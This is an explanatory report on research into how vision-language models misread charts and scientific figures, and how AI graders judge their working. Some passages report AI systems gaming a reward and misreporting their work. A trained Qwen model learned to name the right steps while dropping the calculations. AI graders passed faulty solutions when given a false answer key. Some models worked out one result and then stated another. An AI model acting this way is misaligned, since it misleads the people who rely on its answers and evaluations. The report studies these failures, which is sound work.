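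Yao and colleagues' experiments suggest the same. When GPT-5 first wrote its own findings or summary of the medical images and then answered with that text in view, its accuracy fell by 7.0 to 9.5 percentage points. Summaries written by experts raised its accuracy by 42 points. GPT-5 may have used details of the images that its own descriptions left out or got wrong. The longer input may also have distracted it.

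An unsupported claim suggests that the model misread the chart, and a fully supported explanation suggests that it read the chart correctly, but neither is proof. The strength of the evidence depends on the claim. A model could produce "The line goes up" from memory or from the wording of the question. "The ratio dips to 66 in 2021" is much harder to produce without looking at the chart, unless the model has memorised the figure.

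A better test is to change the evidence. If a model explains its answer by citing a value of 68 for 2019, redrawing the chart with a value of 75 should change both the explanation and the answer. *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* applies this approach to chest X-rays, altering the image or the text in controlled ways to see whether the explanations reflect what influenced the answer. If the explanation stays the same when the answer changes, it has left out something that influenced the answer.

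### Training for supported explanations

Rewarding a model only for correct answers does little to improve its explanations. When Barrios and Jin trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B this way, its accuracy on CRYSTAL rose from 39.9% to 44.3%, but its recall fell from 0.347 to 0.308. In *Faithful GRPO*, Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues found that models trained on answers to spatial questions often wrote reasoning that was inconsistent with their final answer or had little basis in the image.

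Dahiya and Saini trained their model in two stages, first to be competent with charts and then to keep its claims within the evidence. Barrios and Jin's method also starts with answers alone. It then adds a reward for matching the reference steps, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

reward for a correct answer = 0.65 + 0.35 × F1

reward for a wrong answer = 0.3 × 0.35 × F1

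A correct answer scores 1 with perfect steps and 0.65 with no matching steps, so the model can still gain from a lucky guess but gains more by explaining its answer correctly. A wrong answer with perfect steps scores about 0.1.

With this reward, Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy rose to 47.5% and its recall to 0.493. InternVL3.5-4B improved from 37.6% to 45.8%, and its recall went from 0.325 to 0.811 as its explanations grew from 3.8 steps to 9.5. But the reward measures word overlap, so a model can earn it without getting the numbers right. On one geometry problem, Qwen had correctly calculated an area of 200 before training. Afterwards it named the right operations, left out the calculations and answered 100.

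Sinha and colleagues address this weakness by rewarding a model for the data it reads from the chart as well as for its words. Their method, Chart-RVR, trains small models to state the chart type, write out the chart's data as a table, explain the calculation and then answer. Software compares the chart type and the table with the known data. For the debt chart, a model that wrote 61 and 74 would get credit for the years and the column headings but none for the two values. A cell earns credit only if it matches exactly, so 67.9 would earn no more than 61. Sinha and colleagues report that their models were more accurate than others of similar size on six benchmarks, and that the models' explanations were easier to verify.

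The explanation of the calculation is still harder to reward. Chart-RVR scores it by how close its meaning is to a reference explanation, so, like CRYSTAL, it can miss wrong numbers. The model also does not have to use its own table, but a reader can compare the table with the chart and redo the calculation from it. This is not possible when the model writes only that the ratio rose.

Explanations can be corrected without training. Uppaal and colleagues used a second model to flag sentences that misdescribed the image, and had the first model rewrite them before continuing. They tested this with ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, on MMVP, a set of questions about fine visual details.

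| Model that flagged errors | Descriptive sentences that were wrong | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4% | 35.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.1% | 32.0% |
| ThinkLite-VL itself | 6.5% | 33.3% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-VL-72B removed most of the errors from the descriptions, but accuracy rose with one and fell with the other. MMVP has only about 300 questions, so changes this small could be due to chance. The descriptions clearly improved, but any effect on the answers is uncertain. Claude's error reduction may also be somewhat overstated, because the judge that counted the remaining errors, Claude Sonnet 4, is a closely related model and may miss the same mistakes. Its ratings of whether explanations matched the image correlated at 0.69 with human annotators' ratings.

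In *Believing without Seeing* (2026), participants who could not see the image had to decide from a model's explanation whether its answer was right. Showing them a quality score for the explanation improved their accuracy by 11.1% and reduced how often they believed wrong answers. However, they did not judge whether the values in the explanation were correct.

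## Finding the fault when the answer is right

A misreading or false step behind a correct answer does less harm if someone finds it by checking the working. Checking by hand is slow, so researchers often give the job to another AI model. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI graders find errors in physics solutions and whether giving them the correct answer helps.

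They used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of questions, many of which leading models still get wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved every question in numbered steps. For each of the 237 solutions, the team recorded whether the final answer was right and the first step, if any, that contained a false statement. Physicists labelled 174 of the solutions, and two AI models debated all of them. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

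| Final answer | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong | 0 | 83 |

Eight AI graders, ranging from Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, then looked for the first false step in each solution, once without the reference answer and once with it. When they had the answer, they were told it was known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

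The graders' balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they flagged and the share of sound ones they passed) rose from 63.7% to 79.6% when they had the reference answer. Almost all the improvement in finding errors came from solutions with a wrong answer, where the share flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points. On the 24 solutions with a correct answer and a false step, the share flagged changed by −8.3 points, with a 95% interval from −19.6 to +3.0. This is no evidence of improvement, but 24 solutions are too few to establish a decline.

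The overall score is misleading because a program could do well on it without reading any working. If it only compared each final answer with the key, it would flag 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and pass all 130 sound ones, for a balanced accuracy of 88.8%. That is above the graders' average, but the program would miss all 24 errors behind correct answers. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers, the graders' balanced accuracy was 58.6% without the key and 59.7% with it (chance is 50%). The average includes some weak graders, while Claude Fable 5 reached 84.4% on the full set without the key.

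### A false answer key

The team then kept the solutions fixed and changed the answer key. Suppose a solution contains an error and gives 12 when the correct answer is 15. With 15 as the key, the grader can see that something went wrong. Yeadon and colleagues instead told seven of the graders that the solution's own answer, 12 in this example, was known to be correct. They did this for 82 wrong solutions.

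With the false key, the share of solutions flagged was 65.9 points lower than with the true key and 38.9 points lower than with no key, so losing the true key explains only part of the drop. In 177 cases, a grader working without a key had correctly identified the first false step. Graders passed 2 of those solutions when given the true key and 98 when given the false one. Stronger graders were just as vulnerable. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the solutions without a key and 19.2% with the false one.

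Conversely, when the team gave the grader a wrong answer as the key for 50 sound solutions, its flagging rate rose by 58.0 points compared with the true key. In 82.9% of the new flags, the grader reported a fault in a step of the working instead of the conclusion, so a teacher reading those reports would find a specific fault described in a sound step.

A match with a reliable answer key is real evidence that the working is sound. Among these 237 solutions, 45% contain a false step, but only 16% of those with a correct answer do. A grader looking for faults behind correct answers still needs evidence from the working, because a match is evidence only from the answer. Keys are also less reliable than they look. Of the 99 questions that Yeadon and colleagues reviewed closely, 16 came with a reference answer they judged incorrect or physically defective, and they corrected the keys of those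 they kept.

False keys cause similar errors on easier questions. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook questions. The models' average mark was off by 12.7% of the available marks without a reference solution, 8.3% with a correct one and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. Some correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution.

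However, graders do not always defer to the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), models were told to follow a key when grading short factual answers, but the researchers had sometimes replaced the key with a wrong one. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o followed the key correctly in 98.5% of cases with the original keys but in only 49.8% with random replacements, because it often relied on what it already knew. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. The two studies' results may differ because a grader that knows the answer can overrule a false key, while one grading a very hard physics problem has less knowledge to set against it, but neither team tested this.

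### Slips, repairs and luck

Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 false steps behind correct physics answers by how each error affected the argument, and not all of them were lucky guesses.

| Kind of error | Solutions | Flagged without the key | Flagged with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or repaired later | 8 | 45.3% | 35.9% |
| In a side claim the answer did not need | 7 | 44.6% | 37.5% |
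| A slip that left the result unchanged | 7 | 57.1% | 55.4% |
| Undermined the argument | 2 | 87.5% | 56.2% |

In one repaired error, a solution stated that a matrix had rank 1. Several steps later it calculated the rank as *d* and then reached the correct result. The first statement might confuse a reader, but the final argument doesn't use it.

Some errors remain in a finished solution without affecting the answer. One solution gave the wrong phase for a wave passing through a slab, but the question asked only for the wave's amplitude. Another included the same wrong factor, equal to either 1 or −1, in two places. The two factors multiplied to 1, so the result was right. Anyone who copied only half of that calculation would have copied the error without the second factor that cancelled it.

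In the two remaining cases, the models were right by luck. One question was whether the last quantity in a group goes up or down when a mute is placed on a violin's bridge. That quantity was a resonance frequency, but the model predicted a decrease in an amplitude instead. "Down" was correct because the mute's mass also lowers the frequency. The other question was how many values in a physical spectrum lie below 14. The model's count relied on the claim that the non-zero values come in identical pairs. The two relevant values actually differ, at about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. With a threshold of 11.8, the same argument would have given the wrong count.

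Two of the 154 correct solutions were lucky, a rate of 1.3%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%, and the lead author had to decide the labels for 16 of the 24 errors. Even so, when these three models got a hard physics question right, their argument nearly always supported the answer. The questions were chosen to make guessing difficult and contained no images, so the rate does not carry over to charts.

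Sorting errors this way would make the chart results easier to interpret. In Khanbayov and Kurban's five-bar example, slightly misreading the short bar Q3 is harmless. Reading South as 70 and Site D as 60 correctly identifies South as the tallest bar, but only by luck, because Site D is actually 92.8. Khanbayov and Kurban count both kinds of error together, as do Dahiya and Saini in their count of unsupported explanations.

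### Errors planted in correct solutions

Errors behind correct answers are rare in good models' work, so other researchers plant them. In *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) used a program to edit 720 correct maths solutions. Three AI graders then decided whether to accept each solution's reasoning.

| Edit | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
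|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Final answer changed everywhere it appears | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle made no measurable difference to any of the three graders. The solutions in the last row contain more errors than those in the row above, but their working agrees with the wrong answer, and the first two graders accepted them more often. A lenient grader might reasonably treat one altered number as a typing slip, but not the errors in the last row. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps used the altered number.

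In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) planted flaws that are harder to excuse, such as a missing step or a circular argument, in solutions but kept the answers right. Nine models each solved at least 94.7% of the underlying problems. When grading, o1 marked down the smallest share of the flawed solutions (25.2%) and Claude Fable 5 the largest (83.4%), while GPT-5 marked down 51.6%. On an easier subset, people solved 80.8% of the problems and marked down 74.5% of the flawed solutions.

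In one problem, a boy has 60 toy vehicles, with twice as many cars as trucks, and the student must find the number of trucks. The flawed solution asserts that 20 is "axiomatically mandated" without deriving it. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. In its comments, it credited the student with adding the number of trucks to twice that number to get 60, which the student had only half stated and never used to work out the answer.

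Sun and colleagues tested whether the correct answer was causing such approvals, using flawed solutions that four open-weight models had passed. They replaced each model's internal state at the answer with its state for the same solution with a wrong answer. The verdict flipped in 52% to 86% of cases, depending on the model, so the right answer was part of the reason the models accepted the bad working.

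Reading the working more carefully would not catch every error. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) examined maths solutions that had reached a wrong answer and found a false equation in only 32.9% of them. In the rest, every equation was true and the model had made some other mistake, such as misreading the question. Misreading a chart likewise leads to correct arithmetic on wrong values.

### Rechecking the image

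A model that still has the chart could catch such an error itself. *Seeing Is Not Checking* (Lyu, Shi and Wang, 2026) tested whether ten open-weight models do. The models write out their working before they answer. The researchers wrote the first sentence of this working, which was a false statement about the image, a true one, or a neutral sentence about examining the image carefully. The model then continued from there.

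One chart question asks for a company's combined revenue from hospitality software in 2019 and 2020. The 2019 bar shows 0.29 billion dollars, and the correct total is 0.46 billion. The false statement gives a higher figure for 2019. A model that uses that figure will answer 0.57 billion, but one that reads the bar can still answer 0.46 billion.

The test has 1,000 questions about photographs, 1,000 about charts and 1,000 about maths problems shown as page images. Lyu and colleagues scored each model only on questions it answered correctly both without an added sentence and with the true sentence added, so inability to read the image cannot explain the failures.

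| Average of ten models | Photographs | Charts | Maths pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after the neutral sentence | 94.3% | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Correct after the false statement | 49.8% | 69.1% | 77.6% |
| Gave the answer the false statement implied | 46.0% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

On charts, the models recovered from the false statement about seven times in ten on average, but the rate varied widely between models. Gemma-4-26B recovered 98.5% of the time and ERNIE-4.5-VL 38.7%. The models recovered somewhat more often when the question asked for a value directly (74.4%) than when it needed several steps (67.7%).

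The researchers also replaced each image with text containing the same facts, which for charts was the data table. On questions the models could answer in both forms, average recovery rose from 50% to 86% for photographs, from 69% to 79% for charts and from 78% to 87% for maths. Checking a statement against an image is therefore harder for models than checking it against text. On charts, though, Qwen3.5-9B rose from 57% to 96% while Kimi-VL-A3B fell from 42% to 35%, so for some models the problem is mostly that they rely on what is already in their working.

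Recovery refers only to the final answer. In more than half of the recoveries in a sample of 3,000 responses, the models used the true value without mentioning the earlier false statement. In 742 of all 24,451 responses, the model reached the wrong answer in its working and then gave the right one. Someone who graded only the final answers would miss both problems.

Prompting a model to check does not reliably help. Adding "Let me check this condition against the image" after the false statement raised ERNIE-4.5-VL's recovery on charts by 29.5 points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 14.5. When the same cue followed a true statement, Qwen3.6-35B kept its correct answer only 79.6% of the time. Training worked better: after Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned InternVL3.5-8B on examples in which a model checks a false statement and corrects it, its recovery on charts rose from 59.5% to 90.2%. Training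 on the same questions with true statements raised it only to 71.1%.

These rates may overstate how well the models perform, because the researchers inserted the error themselves and kept only questions that each model could read correctly. A model that misreads 68 as 63 on its own may make the same mistake when it checks.

### Asking for evidence without knowing the answer

All the graders so far judged whether something was wrong. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, instead asked whether the model had enough information to justify its answer. He gave Qwen3-32B small tables of candidates with one value missing, told it that missing means unknown, and allowed it one request to look the value up.

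In one table, a candidate qualifies only with a YES in all three fields. The model must name the candidate if exactly one qualifies, and otherwise reply that the answer is not established. Lucas has three. Emma has two, and her third value is missing. The model answered "Lucas" without looking it up. Two hidden worlds fit what it had seen:

| Emma's missing value | Who qualifies | Correct response | "Lucas" is |
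|---|---|---|---|
| NO | Lucas | Lucas | Right by accident |
| YES | Lucas and Emma | Not established | Wrong |

The model's answer had the same support in both cases, but a grader with the answer key would mark it right in one and wrong in the other.

Bronder wrote a program that detects unsupported answers without using an answer key. Once the model names a candidate, the program tries each possible value for the missing data and works out the correct response for each. If the responses differ and the model hasn't looked the value up, its answer is unsupported. The program then fetches the real value and lets the model answer again.

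He tried this on 64 cases in which the missing value mattered. The model looked the value up in 41 of them, replied "not established" in 2 and gave an unsupported answer in 21. Of those 21 answers, 10 were wrong and 11 were right by accident. After seeing the missing value, the model corrected all 10 wrong answers and kept the 11 right ones, which now had evidence behind them. Correct answers rose from 54 to 64, and supported answers from 43 to 64.

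Rechecking only the wrong answers would have required the answer key and left the 11 lucky answers unsupported. The near-even split is not evidence of how common lucky answers are elsewhere, because Bronder built each question with one world where the unsupported answer is right and one where it is wrong.

To test whether the model changed its answers merely because it got a second turn, he collected 33 unsupported answers from 512 new responses and replayed each one three ways. The model withdrew all 33 answers when the missing value contradicted them and kept all 33 when the value supported them. It also kept all 33 when the reply had the same format but contained no value.

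The result comes from one version of one model and two kinds of artificial table. Gemma 4 31B looked up the missing value in all 512 of its responses, so it gave no unsupported answers to correct. Bronder did not measure how often the program would request unneeded evidence in ordinary use, or whether evidence would change a "not established" answer to a correct name.

He did not test charts, but the idea could be adapted by treating an uncertain reading like a missing value. Suppose a model reads the debt ratio as 68 and then 71, and each reading could be off by 2 points. The true change could be anywhere from −1 to +7, so the readings alone don't establish a rise, and the program would request the underlying data. In the five-bar chart, it would request data for South and Site D, which are one unit apart, but not for Q3. The hard part would be setting the margin of error, which requires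 knowing how accurately the model reads that kind of chart.

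## Scientific, engineering and government figures

The margin of error to allow depends on how well current models read the figures that professionals use. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests this with 161 questions about images from life-science research, such as gels, cell counts and maps of DNA. The models can run code and enlarge or crop the images. Each model answers every question three times and gets credit only if all three answers are right. On 6 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 103 questions (64%), two more than GPT-6 Astra.

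Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, also published step-by-step records of models working on five of the questions. These records show more about how a model reached its answer than the score does.

### Finding protein spot 22

One question shows a gel, a slab of jelly that separates proteins by weight. A ladder of proteins with known weights gives the scale on the vertical axis. The image is only 412 by 409 pixels, and the model has to find the spot numbered 22 and estimate the range its weight falls in. The reference answer is 40–50 kilodaltons (kDa).

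GPT-6 Astra checked the image's size, opened the image, and then made and opened a copy four times as large. It answered 40–50 kDa without measuring anything or drawing any lines.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the same answer after 18 turns. It enlarged the gel, cropped the area around the spot, located the bands of the ladder and raised the contrast. It then ran code to convert vertical positions into weights:

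| Mark | Pixels from the top | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the printed label "22" | 159 | 53.0 kDa |
| Tip of the arrow | 168.5 | 49.7 kDa |
| Centre of the faint spot | 172 | 48.7 kDa |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174 | 48.1 kDa |

Grok 4.7 viewed the image 20 times over 27 turns and gave the wrong answer, 50–70 kDa. Artificial Analysis suggests that it used the position of the printed label, which is at 53 kDa, instead of the spot. But a model that mistook the tip of the arrow for the spot would read 49.7 kDa and still give the correct range, 40–50 kDa. The tip is only about one pixel below the 50 kDa level.

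GPT-6 Astra may have done that. Its record shows that it opened the enlarged image just before answering, but not which mark it used. Artificial Analysis credits the model's visual accuracy, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the record.

Claude's record is easier to check, because anyone can look at row 172 of the image and see whether the spot is there. Software calculated the weights during the run, so they are more than a description written afterwards. The model still chose which pixels to treat as the spot, so if it had already settled on an answer, it could have chosen pixels that fit it.

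More inspection did not reliably improve results. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% across all the questions and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question.

### Reading with and without tools

The questions come from Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, who first tested models on the images alone. The best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, averaged 26.5%, and no model got more than 17% of the questions right three times out of three. Lau and colleagues then let the models inspect the images with code. These are averages over three runs:

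| Model | Image alone | With code tools | Tokens used, compared with image alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 24.4% | 65.8% | 139 times |
| Kimi K3 | 20.9% | 64.2% | 28 times |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 26.5% | 60.7% | 432 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.5% | 49.1% | 40 times |
| GLM-4.6V | 10.8% | 7.0% | 10 times |

Lau and colleagues conclude that the models had much of the scientific knowledge they needed but could not apply it through vision alone. Their breakdown of errors made without tools supports this: an AI classifier attributed between 83% and 93% of each model's errors to reading or interpreting the image, and much smaller shares to arithmetic or wrong scientific principles. However, the models with tools also did far more work per question, so measurement may not account for the whole gain. The surrounding software also affected scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 49.1% in one agent program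 and 40.4% in another.

Lau and colleagues graded only final answers and classified only the wrong ones. Some of the faults they found would also produce correct answers. One question shows a map of a plasmid, a ring of DNA, and asks which features are at least 600 base pairs long. GLM-4.6V named the gypsy insulators because they are "typically" that long, but on this map they are shorter. Relying on typical length would have given the correct answer for ampR, a resistance gene on the same map, which is longer than 600 base pairs there and usually is in other plasmids.

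In another case, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to list every hydrogen bond that a protein forms only when another molecule binds to it. It listed the three real bonds and three that do not exist, so its answer was wrong. If the question had been only whether one of the real bonds was present, the model would have been right and nobody would have seen the invented bonds.

### Repeated tries and close variants

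Kimi K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra each solved about three quarters of the VIALS-AA questions at least once in three attempts. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the questions all three times, but Kimi solved only 45%. Of the questions each model solved at least once, GPT-6 Astra therefore got about 84% right every time and Kimi about 60%.

Requiring three correct answers removes most lucky guesses. A guess with a 1-in-8 chance of being right has a 1-in-512 chance of being right three times, if the guesses are independent. The rule cannot remove a mistake that the model makes every time, so a model that always took the arrow tip for the protein spot would get full marks.

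*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses question variants as well as repeated trials. Its 544 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, are easy for people. They form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants that test the same skill but may have different answers. Eighteen models answered every question six times.

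The strictest score is the chance that 16 answers, four to each question in a family, are all right. If a model answers one question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four of those answers picked at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from *c*. The family's score is the product of the four results. Suppose a model gets 23 of its 24 answers right. Three questions score 1 and the fourth scores 5/15, so the family scores one third.

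| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 answers in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's first three scores are almost the same, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. A user who asked it the same question again would rarely see a different answer and might be reassured by that. GPT-6 Luna gives mixed answers to roughly a quarter of the questions, so asking again would expose many more of its errors.

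Asking variants of a question exposes some of the errors that repeating it misses. In most families where one of the 12 best models failed at all, it failed on only one question and answered the other three correctly on all six tries. Some variants are harder than others, so those three correct answers were not necessarily lucky. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which accounted for 78 failed answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

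Kelly and colleagues used an AI judge to classify the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. In 8%, the model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the detail that had changed. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high improved its strictest score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones.

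The judge also found 42 cases in which the response worked out the correct result step by step and then stated a different one.

Only 28 of the questions are about charts, and the published accuracy figures group them with other visual tasks. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in an earlier panel had failed it, so the failure rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday questions of the same kind. They did not check the correct answers for misreadings.

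### Charts used at work

The 100 chart tasks that Garre and colleagues collected from professionals are much harder. They tested 18 models in 30 configurations, without tools, and gave each configuration 20 tries at every task. Average scores ranged from 9.0% to 45.0%. Leading models score around 90% on CharXiv and above 80% on ChartMuseum, so a high score on those benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can read an engineer's design chart.

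Some of the gap comes from how Garre and colleagues chose the tasks. They tested each candidate task on leading models and kept it only if at least one model failed in a meaningful way. A score of 45% therefore doesn't mean the model would misread more than half of the charts an engineer sees in a normal week.

A final answer can reveal the chart reading behind it, as in one engineering task. Engineers lay an apron of loose rock where a pipe discharges water, to stop the ground washing away. The task is to find the apron's minimum width for a 48-inch pipe carrying 73 cubic feet of water a second. That flow is below the range of the chart's curve for that pipe size, so normal practice is to take the curve's lowest value, a length of 26 feet, and add the pipe's diameter of 4 feet. The answer is 30 feet, and the accepted range is 29 to 31.

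A model that uses the right formula passes only if it reads the length as 25 to 27 feet, so a correct answer is good evidence of a correct reading. One model extended the curve beyond the chart, read a length of about 32 feet, added three times the diameter and answered 44. With that invented formula, it would have passed only if it had misread the length as 17 to 19 feet.

### How strict grading reduces luck

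Other experts checked the accepted range that each task's writer had set. The ranges are not always tighter than the usual 5% rule:

| Answer | Range set by the expert | Range under a 5% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Height of a four-year-old girl at the 50th percentile: 101 cm | 100–101 cm | 96–106 cm |
| Width of the rock apron: 30 feet | 29–31 feet | 28.5–31.5 feet |
| Temperature at which a compound forms in an alloy: 350 °C | 330–370 °C | 332.5–367.5 °C |

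The difference matters most for the growth chart. The 25th and 75th percentile curves are each only about 3 cm from the 50th, so a model could read the wrong curve and still pass under the 5% rule. The alloy diagram can be read less precisely, and the expert's range for it is slightly wider than 5%.

Errors can still cancel when the ranges are narrow, since readings of 63 and 66 also give the debt chart's rise of 3 points. The question therefore has to ask for both values, and the grader has to require both.

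Suppose two models read the debt chart, and their readings scatter around the true values with standard deviations of 0.5 points and 4 points.

| What the model must get right | Careful model passes | Careless model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the ratio rose | Almost 100% | 70% |
| Both values, within 5% | Almost 100% | 38% |
| Both values, within 1 point | 91% | 4% |

If each model supplies half of the responses, the careful model accounts for 59% of the correct "it rose" answers and 96% of the responses with both values within 1 point.

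All-or-nothing grading works the same way when the answer is a set. One task uses a wind rose, a chart of how often the wind blows from each direction, and asks for the three directions with the most strong wind. The answer is south, south-south-west and west, but one model gave south-west instead of west. Partial credit would have earned it two thirds of the marks, but Garre and colleagues gave it none. With 16 directions to choose from, a model that identified two correctly and guessed the third at random would pass one time in 14.

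The drawback is that near misses score the same as large errors. One model followed the correct curve on the growth chart but reported 101.5 cm, half a centimetre above the accepted range. It scored zero, as did the model that made the rock apron 14 feet too wide.

Strict grading also does not prevent a model from answering from memory. The growth chart comes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and its heights are public statistics, so a model could recall 101 cm without tracing the curve. Garre and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer from the prompt alone, but they report no blind test.

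### Government statistics

The same doubt applies to most charts that governments publish. *HakushoBench* (Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,053 questions about charts and tables in 33 Japanese white papers, official reports on subjects such as defence, energy and welfare. Gemini 3 Pro answered 93.9% correctly, or 93.5% when told to think step by step. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, scored 85.8%, and GPT-5.1 scored 67.9%.

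Sugiura and colleagues checked 50 of the answers that Gemini 3 Pro got wrong in the step-by-step runs:

| Cause | Answers |
|---|---|
| Misread the chart or table | 22 |
| Ambiguous reference answer | 13 |
| The AI judge rejected a correct answer | 9 |
| Faulty reasoning | 3 |
| Misread text, lacked outside knowledge or miscounted | 3 |

The model was at fault in only 28 of the 50. If that sample is typical, the model's true error rate is about 3.6% instead of 6.5%. With a sample this small, it could plausibly be from 2.7% to 4.5%.

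Because the check covered only answers marked wrong, it could only raise the model's score. Nobody examined a sample of the correct answers for misreadings. Sugiura and colleagues tested the judge on 100 answers from all the models, and a human grader disagreed with it on five, all of which the judge had rejected and the human accepted. The judge therefore seems unlikely to pass wrong answers, but it is given only the text of the answer, so it cannot check how the model reached it.

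The answers are hard to guess because none of the questions are multiple-choice or yes-or-no. At least 634 questions are also harder to answer from memory than a question about a single figure would be, because they need several steps. To calculate a ratio, for example, a model would have to remember two values.

Sugiura and colleagues accept that some of the images or related information may have been in the models' training data. They used only the latest edition of each white paper and had people write new questions, which makes it unlikely that the models had seen the questions and answers themselves. They also ran a blind test, but only on Qwen3-VL 8B, a small open-weight model:

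| What the model received with the question | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The image | 42.6% |
| Text that software extracted from the image | 28.2% |
| Nothing | 6.1% |

They conclude that a model cannot solve the benchmark from memorised statistics. That is fair for the model they tested, but a larger model may remember much more. GPT-4o, for example, recalled past US unemployment rates almost exactly in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' tests. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the white papers without the images is unknown, so it is unclear how much of its 93.9% depends on reading the images.

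This matters most to an official with an unpublished draft. A model may answer correctly about last year's white paper because its training data included last year's unemployment rate, but that data can't include a figure that nobody has released. A model that scores well on public statistics could therefore be less accurate on new ones.

An evaluator could use the white papers to test whether a model reads a chart or recalls the figure from memory. Sugiura and colleagues left out older editions because they repeat many of the same charts with updated figures. The evaluator could ask the same question about two editions and check whether the answer changes with the data. Ideally, one edition would have been published after the model's training data ended, because a model that relied on memory would then tend to give the old figure.

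Some use of prior knowledge is legitimate. Sugiura and colleagues marked 148 questions as requiring knowledge from outside the image. One is about the place on a rainfall map closest to Cape Erimo, and answering it requires knowing where the cape is. An evaluation of such questions has to separate the knowledge a model is supposed to already have from the values it should read from the chart.

### How people check the readings

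The people who built these benchmarks had to check readings themselves. Lau and colleagues had a second expert, and often a third, answer each question without seeing the original answer. They kept a question only if the answers agreed or the experts reached a consensus afterwards. Sugiura and colleagues also had a second person answer every question independently.

A laboratory or ministry could check a model's readings the same way, by having someone read the values before seeing the model's answer. This would avoid the problem Yeadon and colleagues found in AI graders, which often accepted faulty working when told that the final answer was right. But it saves little labour. Lau and colleagues' experts averaged 16 minutes per question, including a written justification, so one person would need about 43 hours for all 161 questions.

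Checking only the answers a model is unsure of would miss most of the errors. Lau and colleagues asked models without tools to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Seven models gave enough low ratings for a comparison, and their answers rated 4 or 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the rest. But no model got more than 30% of its high-confidence answers right. Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5 gave high ratings to more than 96% of their answers.

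A record of measurements may be a better compromise. A reviewer could use Claude's table for the protein gel to check the position of the spot without repeating the whole analysis. Grok's record is also useful, because its last marked-up image has circles around the label and the arrow tip, and a biologist could see at once that neither is the spot. Artificial Analysis did not test whether reviewers catch more misreadings when they have such records.

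There is much less evidence from ordinary work. Experts surveyed by Lau and colleagues agreed that interpreting the image had commercial or economic value for 81% of the tasks. That shows the readings matter, but not how scientists check readings supplied by a model. None of these benchmarks covers a laboratory, engineering firm or ministry that uses AI to read figures, so they cannot show how often staff go back to the chart when an answer looks right, or how often a misread value is used in a decision. A first experiment could give analysts correct answers, some with a misread value in the working, and count how many of those values they correct before using the numbers.
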